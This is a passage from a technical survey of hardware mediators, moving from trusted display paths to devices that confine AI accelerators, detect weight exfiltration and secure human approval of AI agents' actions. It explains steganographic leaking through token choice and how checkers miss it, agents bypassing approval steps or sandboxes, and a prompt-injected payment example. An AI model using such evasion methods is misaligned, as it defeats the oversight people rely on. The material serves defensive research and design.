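The strongly trusted circuits are small enough to verify with mathematical proofs. Yao and colleagues wrote them in 1,630 lines of a hardware description language and 800 lines of Python. They proved 20 theorems, including that only the current holder can use a mailbox, that nobody can take it away early, and that the mailbox erases its contents when it changes hands.

The software for these proofs uses k-induction. It checks that a property holds for the first *k* clock cycles after a reset, and that whenever the property has held for *k* cycles in a row, it must hold in the next one. Together, the two checks cover every later cycle, which testing cannot do. Through this work, the researchers found and fixed an error in how mailboxes passed from one owner to another.

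The theorems don't cover the roughly 39,000 lines of C in OctopOS and its emulator. Yao and colleagues also didn't analyse whether the software for trusted programs leaks information through its timing, and they exclude physical attacks. A proof about a circuit description applies to the hardware only if the factory built that circuit, and Huang says owners can't fully check this.

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved more about simpler devices in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022). Their proofs cover hardware and software together and show that the signals on a device's wires reveal nothing beyond what its specification allows, even through timing. One of the three verified devices, which generates login codes, has 2,950 lines of hardware description and 360 lines of software. The proofs don't cover power consumption or radio emissions,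 and the device has no text editor, font renderer or video input. Proofs this thorough are realistic for a login token but still far out of reach for a mediator that displays all the world's scripts.

### The other wires in the display cable

If the host can break into a mediator over a cable, an attacker doesn't need to alter the mediator before delivery. An HDMI cable carries the picture, sound, the monitor's identification data, control messages and, in some versions, network traffic. The receiving device needs code to handle each of these, and an error in that code could let the host take over a monitor or mediator.

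In 2016 Ang Cui and colleagues reverse-engineered the controller in a Dell monitor and loaded code onto it that changed what appeared on the screen. Neither Fidelius nor ProtectIOn would detect such an attack.

CuVoodoo publishes the design of a small HDMI firewall, based on work that Ricordel and Lopes Esteves of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI presented in 2021. It plugs into the monitor and passes only audio and video. The computer needs the monitor's identification data to choose a suitable resolution, so the owner first copies that data into a memory chip on the firewall. The owner then breaks off a tab, which makes the memory read-only. From then on, the computer reads the copy, and its only lines to the monitor carry picture and sound.

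The firewall works with only one monitor unless the owner rewrites the memory. The owner should also make the copy on a computer they trust, because a hostile one could write false data. In front of a mediator, the firewall would block attacks through the side wires, but the mediator would still have to process the host's picture, so a hostile host could still exploit an error in the mediator's pattern detector or QR reader.

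### Updates

Whoever controls a mediator's updates controls the mediator, but errors in a mediator that can't be updated are permanent. jaseg's switch inside the case stops the host from updating the mediator, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer or an attacker who has taken over a developer's computer, as happened at Safe before the Bybit theft.

Owners can defend themselves better if they can compile the published source and get exactly the file that the developer distributes. Baochip's makers set up its bootloader, the first program that the chip runs, so that anyone can do this. A developer who added a back door would then have to publish it in the source or risk someone noticing that the files differ. This protects owners only if people compare the files and read the source.

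### What leaks without a break-in

The cable between the mediator and the monitor carries the protected text in readable form and gives off weak radio signals. In *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024), Fernández, Martínez and colleagues picked up these signals from HDMI cables and connectors with an ordinary software-defined radio, a receiver whose signal processing runs on a computer. HDMI encodes each colour value in ten bits, which makes the received picture hard to read, so they trained a neural network to reconstruct it. Its character error rate was more than 60 percentage points lower than that of earlier freely available software.

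The attacker needs an antenna close enough to receive the signal, so this threatens a diplomat more than a bank customer. Shielding helps, and Precursor's makers say that the metal shield over its electronics reduces these emissions. A mediator connected to a desktop monitor by a long HDMI cable lacks this protection.

The host may have its own camera. In *Private Eye* (2022), Long, Yan and colleagues used a webcam to read text reflected in the glasses of the person in front of the screen. In a laboratory, they recognised letters 10 millimetres high with more than 75 percent accuracy, using a 720p webcam. Normal text on a screen is much smaller, so at that resolution mainly headlines and large print are at risk, though better cameras will read smaller letters.

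The microphone is a greater risk for passwords. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) trained a neural network on the sounds of a laptop's keys. It identified 95 percent of key presses from a nearby phone's recording and 93 percent from a recording made over Zoom. They trained it on the same laptop they attacked, which would be difficult for an outsider but is easy for a hostile host behind a mediator. In normal mode, the host receives every keystroke along with its sound, and can use both to train a network. When the user switches to trusted mode, the host stops receiving the keystrokes, but its microphone can still pick up their sound.

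A microphone would also reveal the keystroke timing that Fidelius hides. None of the mediators described so far prevents this, so the user has to disconnect the host's microphone and disconnect or cover its camera before typing a secret.

### Whether AI makes a large TCB costlier

Security engineers have advised designers since the 1970s to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small. In 2026, Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argued that this had become more urgent. The essay builds on security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability.

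Neither the essay nor the passage it quotes gives a measurement for that factor. Even if the factor is correct, its effect depends on how large the TCB already is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that code contains one exploitable error per 10,000 lines, and that AI raises the probability of attackers finding each error from 1 percent a year to 10 percent.

| Lines in the TCB | Chance of at least one find a year, before | After |
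|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 65% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The largest system hardly changes, because attackers could already get in. The system in the middle row loses the most, and it is about the size of the IOHub's Linux software, excluding the kernel, as Dhar and colleagues count it. Running a small program on a standard Linux system was a reasonable shortcut for a prototype, but if the argument is even roughly right, it would be a poor choice for a product.

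The smallest system's risk also rises tenfold in this example, but its makers can use the same AI tools to search its 10,000 lines before they release the device, and can prove some of its properties. In a large system, the defenders have to fix nearly every error, because an attacker needs only one.

The essay also calls for proof that the small program is the one running, since an attacker could replace it with an equally small imitation. It recommends hardware that the user owns, such as a security key whose manufacturer signs a statement that the private key was created inside and can't leave. Huang rejects this kind of assurance because it makes the owner depend on the manufacturer, and he trusts vendors least of all in his threat model.

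The two positions suit different people. A bank that never sees a customer's device needs someone's signature to distinguish the device from software imitating it. An owner with a microscope can inspect the device but can't prove to the bank what they saw. A customer with a device like Precursor could register its public key at a branch. The bank would then know which key to expect without relying on the manufacturer, but would still have to trust the customer about what is inside the device.

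## 2024 to 2026: a hardware mediator around an AI system

The mediators described so far sit next to a person and protect what that person types and reads from a hostile computer. A similar device could sit next to an AI system and limit what the system receives and sends. The AI system would then be the component that nobody has to trust, as the host computer is in the earlier designs.

The idea of confining an AI is older than the hardware for it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an *Oracle AI*, which does nothing except answer questions. They found that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable challenges when the AI is more intelligent than people and may have flawed goals. For example, if an engineer asks the oracle for a pump design and builds the pump, the AI has acted in the world through the engineer, although it produced only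 text.

In 2012 there was no obvious place to put the boundary, but now there is. Large AI models run on expensive, specialised chips in data centres, and all their data must enter and leave those chips over a few known connections.

### A checkpoint on the data path

An *accelerator* is a chip that does most of an AI system's calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexHEG, which encloses each accelerator in a sealed case with a small second processor that controls the accelerator's traffic. ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned a longer account, which appeared in April 2025.

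The designers mainly wanted to help rival states check each other's AI work without a referee they both trust. A state could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. The same parts can also keep a model's data from leaving a building, which is closer to a mediator's job.

The small processor, called the *guarantee processor*, checks the rules and holds the keys, and its design would be public. A *secure enclosure* surrounds both chips and reacts to tampering. The *interlock* is a component on the accelerator's data path. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes making it the only way into the accelerator for data and instructions, so the guarantee processor can watch and stop traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Because the accelerator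 can remain a black box, the design should carry over to new chips fairly easily.

An accelerator's connections carry far more data than a display line with its 0.373 gigabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt them, assuming 75 operations per byte and a chip that performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

share = traffic × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

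| Connection | Gigabytes a second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the accelerator's memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| To neighbouring accelerators | 900 | 3% |
| Towards the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

(The formula in the last row mistakenly shows the memory's traffic, but the result fits 128 gigabytes.) Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead of the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for the interlock. Other companies can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator, and current cards encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second. Amazon uses its own cards in a similar way to separate its customers' virtual machines. An interlock on the card would miss direct traffic between accelerators in the same server, so the sealed case would have to enclose the whole server.

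### One blocked transfer

Suppose a company runs a model on four flexHEG devices, A to D. An intruder has taken over the company's servers and wants to copy the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, to an outside computer, X. The first four steps follow a protocol by Petrie and Aarne.

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data. X is not on the list.
2. A's guarantee processor asks an outside approval service for permission to send data to B, C and D. The service returns a certificate and the public keys of the three devices. It can also set limits on bandwidth or time.
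3. A's guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its output. It also encrypts the session key for B, C and D, and sends it to them.
4. The three devices decrypt the session key, check the approval, and load the key into the circuits on their inputs.
5. The intruder orders A to send the weights to X. The data reach the interlock, and the guarantee processor discards them because it has no approval for X.
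6. The intruder addresses the data to B instead and diverts the packets on the network. X receives them as ciphertext and has no key to read them.

The intruder's only remaining option is to get X approved, so whoever runs the approval service becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB). The flexHEG design would let several parties share control over the rules and would require a minimum number of signatures for any change.

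All of A's recipients use the same session key because AI programs often send the same data to many devices. An intruder who breaks into B can therefore also read what A sends to C and D.

The protocol protects traffic between sealed devices, but a model that serves customers has to send them answers they can read. Encryption can't stop the model from misusing those answers, because the customer is an approved recipient.

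### Data in, nothing out

In *flexHEG*, a talk about the concept he originated, Davidad requires the device's core functions to work behind a data diode, which lets data in but not out. The device could receive signed rules every ten minutes and use signed satellite signals to help determine its location. He requires the diode because people may want to give a very dangerous AI no channel to the outside, and a security system that reports to its makers would create one.

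An operator who dislikes a new rule could unplug the incoming line. Petrie and colleagues would counter this with licences that expire. The guarantee processor has its own clock and stops the accelerator if no new licence arrives in time. Short-lived licences make new rules take effect quickly, but the operator has to deliver them more often. A diode can deliver them automatically without letting data out.

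If nothing can leave, the model can't leak its weights or persuade anyone, but nobody can use its answers either. Even a monitor is a way out. At the data rate of a full HD screen, software that drew a trillion bytes as coloured pixels would need

10¹² / (3.73 × 10⁸) ≈ 2,680 seconds,

or about 45 minutes. A camera in front of the screen would lose much of this data, but a recorder on the display cable would capture all of it.

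### What the designers themselves doubt

Davidad originally envisioned a device that would enforce agreed rules entirely on its own, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Davidad co-wrote, calls this unlikely to be feasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't observe intent, so when a model searches a program for security holes, the device can't tell whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. And no one can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a device to test it automatically while the owner tries to cheat.

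A flexHEG device is also harder to protect physically than a keyboard mediator. The buyer of a keyboard mediator wants it to work, but the owner of a flexHEG device may be the attacker and can work on it undisturbed for months. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, but that the cost per device could not be estimated. This is a serious weakness in a system intended for treaties between states, and inspections would have to make up for it.

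They want the devices ready by 2027, before companies finish the data centres now planned. They roughly estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the replacement would be complete by the end of 2028 at the earliest and possibly not until 2033, so only new firmware or parts added to existing machines could meet the 2027 deadline.

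In 2024 a proof of concept was under construction from ordinary components, for less than $5,000 a unit. The builders didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 report mentions a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail. These measurements can help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but the prototype can't stop a transfer because it isn't on the data path. The same report lists the enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects. It is unclear how much further this work had got by October 2026. FlexHEG is best treated as a design until someone publishes tests of an interlock that keeps up with a real cluster.

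### Communication units inside one chip

The Barkhausen Institut in Dresden has worked out a smaller version in more detail. *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma, 2025) describes a chip design meant to use other companies' AI accelerators without trusting what is inside them. The chip is divided into tiles, each with its own processor or accelerator. A *trusted communication unit* in each tile handles all its messages and memory access. By default, no tile can reach any other. A small kernel on a separate tile sets up the permitted channels, and the communication units enforce them in hardware.

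The paper's example is a home voice assistant. One accelerator turns speech into text, a second works out the command, and a third tile runs the calendar. The first accelerator receives the microphone's data and may send its text only to the second. A hidden function in the first accelerator could not send the recording to the chip's modem, because there is no channel between them.

In a finished layout of an 11-tile chip, the communication unit takes up 7.7 percent of the area of the tile with the AI accelerator. The paper reports no attempts to attack the design. The accelerator performs only 32 billion operations a second, about 62,000 times fewer than Petrie and Aarne's figure for an H100.

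The designers still count every accelerator that an application uses as part of its trusted computing base (TCB), because isolation doesn't make the accelerator's output correct. The speech accelerator could turn "add an entry" into "delete all entries", and the communication unit would pass this on because it is text on a permitted channel.

### Rules that a simple circuit can check

That limit applies to every mediator around an AI. A small device can check a message's outward features, but it can't check how the message will affect its reader.

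| Feature | Example of a rule | What the device needs | What it still can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Data may enter, but nothing may leave | A data diode | Whether the incoming data contain a trick |
| Volume | At most 1 megabit a second | A counter and a clock | Whether a short message contains a secret |
| Destination | Only devices B, C and D | A list of approved keys | What the recipients do with the data |
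| Format | Plain text, up to 1,000 characters | A small parser | Whether the text is true |
| Signature | New rules need three of five signatures | The signers' public keys | Whether the signers were right |

Ordinary circuits can perform such checks. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, for example, describes a data path inside an FPGA that controls which virtual machines may access data, in place of a long chain of network software and access permissions.

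Judging what a message means takes another AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses *classifiers*, AI models that read inputs and outputs as they pass and block a narrow class of information about dangerous weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers occasionally block legitimate requests, and it expects people to find new ways around them. They can still be worth having, but anyone who relies on one has to trust a large trained model that nobody can inspect the way they would inspect a counter.

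A guarantee processor is too small to run a model like that. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the accelerator could run it, while the guarantee processor repeated a random sample of the calculations to check that the accelerator had done them honestly. If the accelerator falsifies a fraction *f* of its calculations and the processor repeats *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

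1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the calculations are falsified and the processor repeats 300, it has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false result. But an attacker may need to change only one calculation, such as the one that produces the final "allowed" or "blocked". A processor that repeats one calculation in 192, roughly the rate Petrie and Aarne would like, would catch that change about 0.5 percent of the time. The processor would have to check such decisive steps every time.

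### 93 days or 8 milliseconds

Volume limits protect large secrets much better than small ones. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 93 days to send at 1 megabit a second. At the same rate, a persuasive message of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, would take 8 milliseconds.

| Limit | A trillion bytes of weights | A message of 1,000 characters |
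|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.008 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | about 250 years | 8 seconds |
| 32 bits a second | about 7,900 years | 4 minutes |

The last row is roughly the speed of a person typing four characters a second.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data from the systems that hold its model weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. The company expects eventually to lower the limits so far that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long they would delay a theft. Anthropic also found it useful that setting the limits first required it to learn which data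 were leaving its systems and why.

A company with many customers can't set the limit very low. A hypothetical service that sends 100 million answers of 4,000 bytes each a day sends 4 × 10¹¹ bytes, so its limit has to be at least 37 megabits a second on average. A thief who used the whole channel could remove the trillion bytes in two and a half days, but no customer would get an answer and somebody would surely notice. Using only 1 percent of the channel would take 250 days. The protection therefore depends on how much spare capacity the operator allows and how closely it watches the traffic.

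Influencing people takes very little bandwidth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

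The AI's advantage in these experiments seemed to come from producing more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A simple device could impose both limits on a conversation without interpreting the text. The AI would still be as persuasive as a coached expert, though, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once unless the device also limited their number. The experiments didn't test whether an AI could persuade a trained guard to remove the limits.

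### Secrets inside ordinary answers

A volume limit restricts how much data can leave, but some of the permitted data may carry a hidden message. *Steganography* is hiding information in an innocent-looking message, for example by making invisible changes to a picture. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to look for information hidden in a language model's normal answers.

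A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates how likely each token is to come next, and the server uses a random number to pick one. If "large" and "big" are equally likely, an intruder who controls the server can choose "large" to send a 0 or "big" to send a 1. The customer still gets a good answer, and an accomplice who knows the rule can read one bit from it.

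To detect this, a trusted computer can repeat the calculation with the random numbers that the server was supposed to use. If the server used them, both should produce the same tokens. But small rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the trusted computer has to tolerate some mismatches, and an intruder can disguise its own changes as these mismatches.

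*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that the checker can update after every answer while limiting the risk of ever raising a false alarm. The checker starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the server's honesty on each answer, at odds that give no expected profit if the server is honest. For an honest server, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. A checker who accepts a 0.1 percent risk of ever raising a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm when the stake reaches 1,000.

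Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 percent of honest answers look suspicious. The checker could double the stake after a suspicious answer and multiply it by 0.98 / 0.99 after any other. For an honest server, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1

If an intruder's changes make 10 percent of answers look suspicious, the stake grows by about 6 percent per answer on a typical run and reaches 1,000 after about 115 answers.

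In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every intruder who ignored the prescribed random numbers. Intruders who took the numbers into account did better, and some who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for all 250 answers of the test. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens, or perhaps a dozen long answers. Leaking the trillion bytes of weights would take 270 trillion tokens. The paper therefore concludes that checking can slow the theft of weights enough but can't protect small secrets.

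The check also assumes that the model can be trusted even though the server can't. If the model had learned to hide messages in its choice of words, the trusted computer would run the same model, get the same words and find nothing wrong.

### Hostile input

Incoming data can also do harm. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so a web page or an email can contain a sentence meant to redirect it. A mediator can check who signed an email and how long it is, but a hostile sentence can pass both checks if it comes from a genuine customer or from an intruder who has taken over the customer's account.

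As with the display mediators, an error in the mediator's parser could let an attacker take control of the mediator. Fixed-length messages with few fields reduce this risk, but they also limit what the AI can do. For example, a model that receives only a question number and returns only "yes" or "no" can send just one bit per answer, but few people would pay to use it.

### Whether the pattern carries over

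The argument for a hardware mediator around an AI is strongest for protecting the model's weights. They are large and should leave only for approved machines, which a counter and a list of keys can enforce. The boundary would also hold if someone misconfigured the software inside it. This is a practical concern, because in 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems from tests that were meant to be isolated. A separate device with a short list of permitted destinations would have given those tests a second barrier, provided the list was correct.

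The argument against it is that an untrusted AI sits at one end of the channel. In a trusted path both ends are honest, so the mediator can protect Anna's letter without understanding it. The AI, however, has to read the question to answer it, and it writes the answer itself. A signature proves that the answer came from the AI unchanged, which doesn't help if the AI wrote it to deceive.

This objection doesn't affect the protection of weights, but it rules out the larger hope that a small, inspectable device could make an untrustworthy AI safe to consult. Such a device can slow the conversation, restrict who takes part and keep an accurate record, but a person still has to judge the AI's answer, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Judging is easier when the AI proposes a single action with a definite recipient and amount, because a separate screen can show the person exactly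 what they are approving.

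## 2026: human approval when an AI agent controls the user's computer

An AI agent that pays invoices and answers email for its user needs much the same access as the user. It reads the screen, types and clicks, and it often works in browser sessions where the user is already logged in. Many agents ask the user for approval before an important action. But the request appears on the computer that the agent operates, and the user's answer passes through that computer too.

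An AI agent that controls the computer puts the user in the position of someone whose computer is compromised. The agent can read what the user types, press the buttons the user would press, and choose how to describe a pending payment. Even without malice, it can do harm by misunderstanding the task or following an instruction that an attacker planted in an email.

Most agents run inside software that restricts them, so they usually control less than a hostile kernel would, but these restrictions can fail. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes how early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a tool meant only for editing files to run commands. An agent with command-line access could also start a program that will answer "yes" once the agent pauses for approval. The researchers therefore assume that the agent controls the whole host. Their tests on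 a commercial cryptocurrency wallet showed that agents often get around an approval step if they can reach the channel it depends on.

### Why the host alone is not enough

I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning that the agent can't take over approval from the human. The model has three parties: a human, the host (which the paper calls the platform), and a service, such as a bank, that carries out the action. The human and the service can communicate only through the host.

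A protocol should have two properties. *Completeness* means that if everyone follows the protocol and the human approves an action, the service accepts it. *Approval-binding* means that the service never accepts an action that the human has not seen and approved, whatever the agent does. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a bank could accept every order to be complete or reject every order to be approval-binding.

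Breckenridge and colleagues prove that these three parties can't have both. Anna starts without any secret, so her response to a request depends only on what the host has shown her and whether she agrees. The agent knows the protocol and everything the host shows her, so it can simulate an Anna who always agrees and send the simulated responses to the bank. The bank then receives exactly the data that a genuine approval would produce. If the protocol is complete, the bank has to accept, although the real Anna has seen nothing.

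A password doesn't change this, because the agent reads it when Anna chooses it on the host. Even if the bank gives it to her in a branch, the agent reads it the first time she types it and can attach it to a different payment.

### Why a secure device can still fail

Approval therefore needs a trusted entity that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone, a hardware device or a bank branch. But a secure device isn't enough either. Suppose Anna buys one, and it generates a private key and sends the matching public key to the bank through the host. The agent replaces that public key with its own, then simulates both the device and Anna. The bank now checks signatures against the agent's key, so it accepts whatever the agent signs, even though Anna's device has kept its private key secret.

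The device's links to the bank and to Anna must each meet a condition:

- The device can send the bank a message that the agent can't forge, or the bank can send the device one that the agent can't read.
- Anna can give the device a response that the agent can't forge, or the device can show her a message that the agent can't read.

If either link fails its condition, the agent can impersonate whoever is at the other end. For every combination of links that meet their conditions, the researchers construct a protocol with both properties. For example, a device with a private screen and no buttons can show Anna the payment with a fresh code. She approves the payment by typing the code into the host, and the device signs it after receiving the code. The agent learns the code only when Anna approves, and the code works only for that payment.

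The theorem doesn't cover how to get a link that the agent can't forge when all the device's traffic passes through the host. In practice, attestation provides one, because the agent can't get a genuine device to sign a statement for a key that the agent made in software. If the customer is honest, registering the key at a branch would also work.

Attestation shows that a genuine device made the key, but not that the device belongs to Anna, so an attacker with a genuine device could try to register it in her name. Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to the setup process to prevent this. For example, the device could be registered before the agent gains control of the host.

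They also define a *strong* version, for services that can't rely on the user's cooperation. An employee who has to approve every transfer might copy the key to the agent to save time, then blame the agent when money goes missing. To prevent this, the attestation also has to show that nobody can copy the key out of the device. The employee can still approve transfers without reading them, but can no longer claim that the agent approved them.

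### Screens, buttons and keys

Breckenridge and colleagues classify devices by their display, input and key. The display matters even if nobody can fake a button press, because the press signals only that Anna approves. An agent that controls the text on the screen also controls what she agrees to.

| Device | Can the agent fake the display? | Can the agent operate the input? | Key | Protection |
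|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Security key without a screen | Yes | No | Attested, can't be copied | None |
| Duo Mobile, approval with a fingerprint | No | No | Not attested to the service | None |
| Ledger Nano X, key derived from the recovery phrase | No | No | Attested, but the owner can copy it | If the user is honest |
| Ledger Nano X, key that stays in the device | No | No | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |
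| Wultra Talisman, a USB device with a screen and keypad | No | No | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | No, if the phone's operating system is intact | No | Attested, can't be copied | Strong |

"None" means only that the device fails this test. A screenless security key still protects logins well against a fake website. Duo Mobile's code is closed, so the researchers make favorable assumptions about its display and fingerprint check. Ledger's devices would need a new app to reach the level in the table.

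### Countersign: a phone as the trusted device

Countersign runs on ordinary Android phones and iPhones. At registration, the app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware, and the service checks an attestation that leads back to Google or Apple. To approve an action, the user reads the text in the app and scans a fingerprint or face. The phone then signs the exact text the app displayed. The sensor sends its result to the secure hardware, so an agent that can tap buttons on the phone can't fake a scan.

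The core logic is about 150 lines of code on each kind of phone and 800 on the server. These counts exclude the phone's operating system, which also has to work correctly. The secure hardware can confirm that the fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen. An attacker who controls the operating system could show Anna one payment and have her sign another.

The service can't reliably detect this. On Android, Countersign requests a new check of the phone with every approval, but the check can miss a kernel attack that happened after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the service can't detect whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions, and it gets no new evidence about the system after registration. Android's Protected Confirmation, which used the secure world to display the message, would have solved much of this problem. Google has deprecated it because few developers used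 it and it was expensive to maintain.

### What the approval has to show

The I-HITL proofs cover an approved message but not its wording, and the Bybit theft showed what can happen when signers can't read what they approve. An agent adds another problem because it often writes the description that the user approves. Under a European Union regulation published in 2018, the authentication code for a remote payment has to depend on the amount and the payee, and the payer has to see both. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to every important action an agent takes.

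In this design, the agent can send requests to the bank only through a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer that holds the credentials. Suppose Anna asks her agent to pay Ben's 200-euro invoice, but a sentence planted in an email makes the agent request a payment of 2,000 euros to another account.

1. The agent sends the gateway the account, the amount and the currency, with the explanation "Paying Ben's invoice of 200 euros".
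2. The gateway converts the request into a standard description *d*, without the explanation. It rejects unknown fields and allows only one amount. Otherwise, an agent could send an amount of 10,000 and a "total" of −10,000, and a check that added them would see zero.
3. The gateway stores *d*, computes its hash *h* = H(*d*), and gives the agent only a reference number *r*.
4. Anna opens the gateway's approval page on her phone. It shows 2,000 euros, the account, and a warning that she has never paid this account before. The agent's explanation is in a separate box marked as untrusted.
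5. Anna sees the wrong amount and refuses. The gateway pays nothing.

The agent then submits the correct payment, which gets a new *d*, *h* and *r*. This time Anna approves it with a *passkey*, a private key that her phone uses to sign in to websites. The phone signs

*c* = H(purpose, *h*, *r*, *n*, *g*)

where *n* is a fresh random number and *g* stands for any permission Anna gives for similar payments later, which is empty here. The label for the purpose keeps the signature from serving anywhere else. The gateway checks the signature, marks *r* as used and carries out the stored *d*. If the agent sends a different amount after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

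Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building agents and could measure this last protection in eight. Four of the eight lacked it, so someone could change an action after the user had approved it.

The gateway protects only the actions that pass through it. If Anna's agent also has a browser that is logged in to her bank, it can make payments there without her approval. I-HITL avoids this by having the bank require the approval, but then every bank has to change its systems.

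### A card drawn by the browser

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that work inside a browser. In its example, a user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but the form behind it orders a transfer of 5000 to mule@evil.com. An ordinary approval prompt copies the label, so the user sees a request to save a draft.

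The new browser instead reads the form it is about to send. It shows the recipient and amount on a card in its own interface, which the web page can't draw on. The card marks details that the user never mentioned, and refusal is selected by default. Just before sending the form, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match the approved ones, because a page can change them at the last moment.

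### What the tests measured

Both groups found large improvements, but neither tested human subjects. Their approvers were simulations with fixed rules or, in one experiment, language models.

| Approver | Attacks that succeed with text from the agent or the page | With text from the action itself |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation that compares the card with the task (Kodathala and colleagues) | 54% | 3% |
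| Simulation that believes the agent's explanation (Kodathala and colleagues) | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the explanation |
| 15 language models (Kodathala and colleagues) | 70% | 2% |
| Simulation that refuses whatever the software marks as risky (Irshad and colleagues) | 72% | 0% |

The first two rows come from 609 combinations of a task and an attack in which the agent lied about its action. The simulation in the first row catches every difference, so Kodathala and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound on the benefit. The second row shows how much the benefit depends on where the approver looks. An accurate card does not help a person who reads only the agent's explanation, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out.

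The agent's description can hide harmful actions. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and sent a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 language models approved this when shown the agent's description but refused when shown the card. The card also led them to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real text. Without the placeholders, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

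Irshad and colleagues ran their test with five AI models as agents. Attacks succeeded 78 percent of the time without any approval step and 72 percent with the ordinary prompt, so the prompt barely helped. With the card, agents completed 78 percent of legitimate tasks instead of 80. The 0 percent attack success rate means that the software marked or stopped every attack in the test, but the simulated user always heeded the marks, so the test doesn't show whether people would. The paper gives the size of the test as 24 scenarios in most places and ten in another.

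### The host, the phone or a separate device

Kodathala and colleagues also showed their card on the agent's own computer, without a phone. The results matched those with the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. A second device matters only when an attack tampers with the computer's display, and none of these attacks did, so the results aren't evidence against using one.

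| | Card in the host's browser | Phone app | Device with its own screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to work correctly | The host's browser and operating system | The app, the phone's operating system and hardware, and Google's or Apple's attestation | The device and its maker's attestation |
| The agent takes over the host | It can forge the card and the answer | The approval still holds | The approval still holds |
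| An attacker takes over the phone | No effect | The attacker can have a different payment signed | No effect |
| Room for text | A large window | A phone screen | Often only a few lines |
| Extra cost to most users | None | None | The device |

A card in the browser is reasonable if the agent can only operate web pages, but a poor choice if the agent can install programs. A phone suits most payments, provided the agent doesn't also control it. For large sums, or for a company whose agents run on many of its machines, the separate device is worth its price because it has less software to attack.

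Passkeys have a weakness here because the phone signs *c* without displaying what it stands for. Anna has to trust the gateway's web page to show the payment that belongs to *c*. This adds the gateway (about 5,600 lines of code), the page (another 610) and the phone's browser to the TCB. A device that both displays the text and signs it needs neither the page nor the browser.

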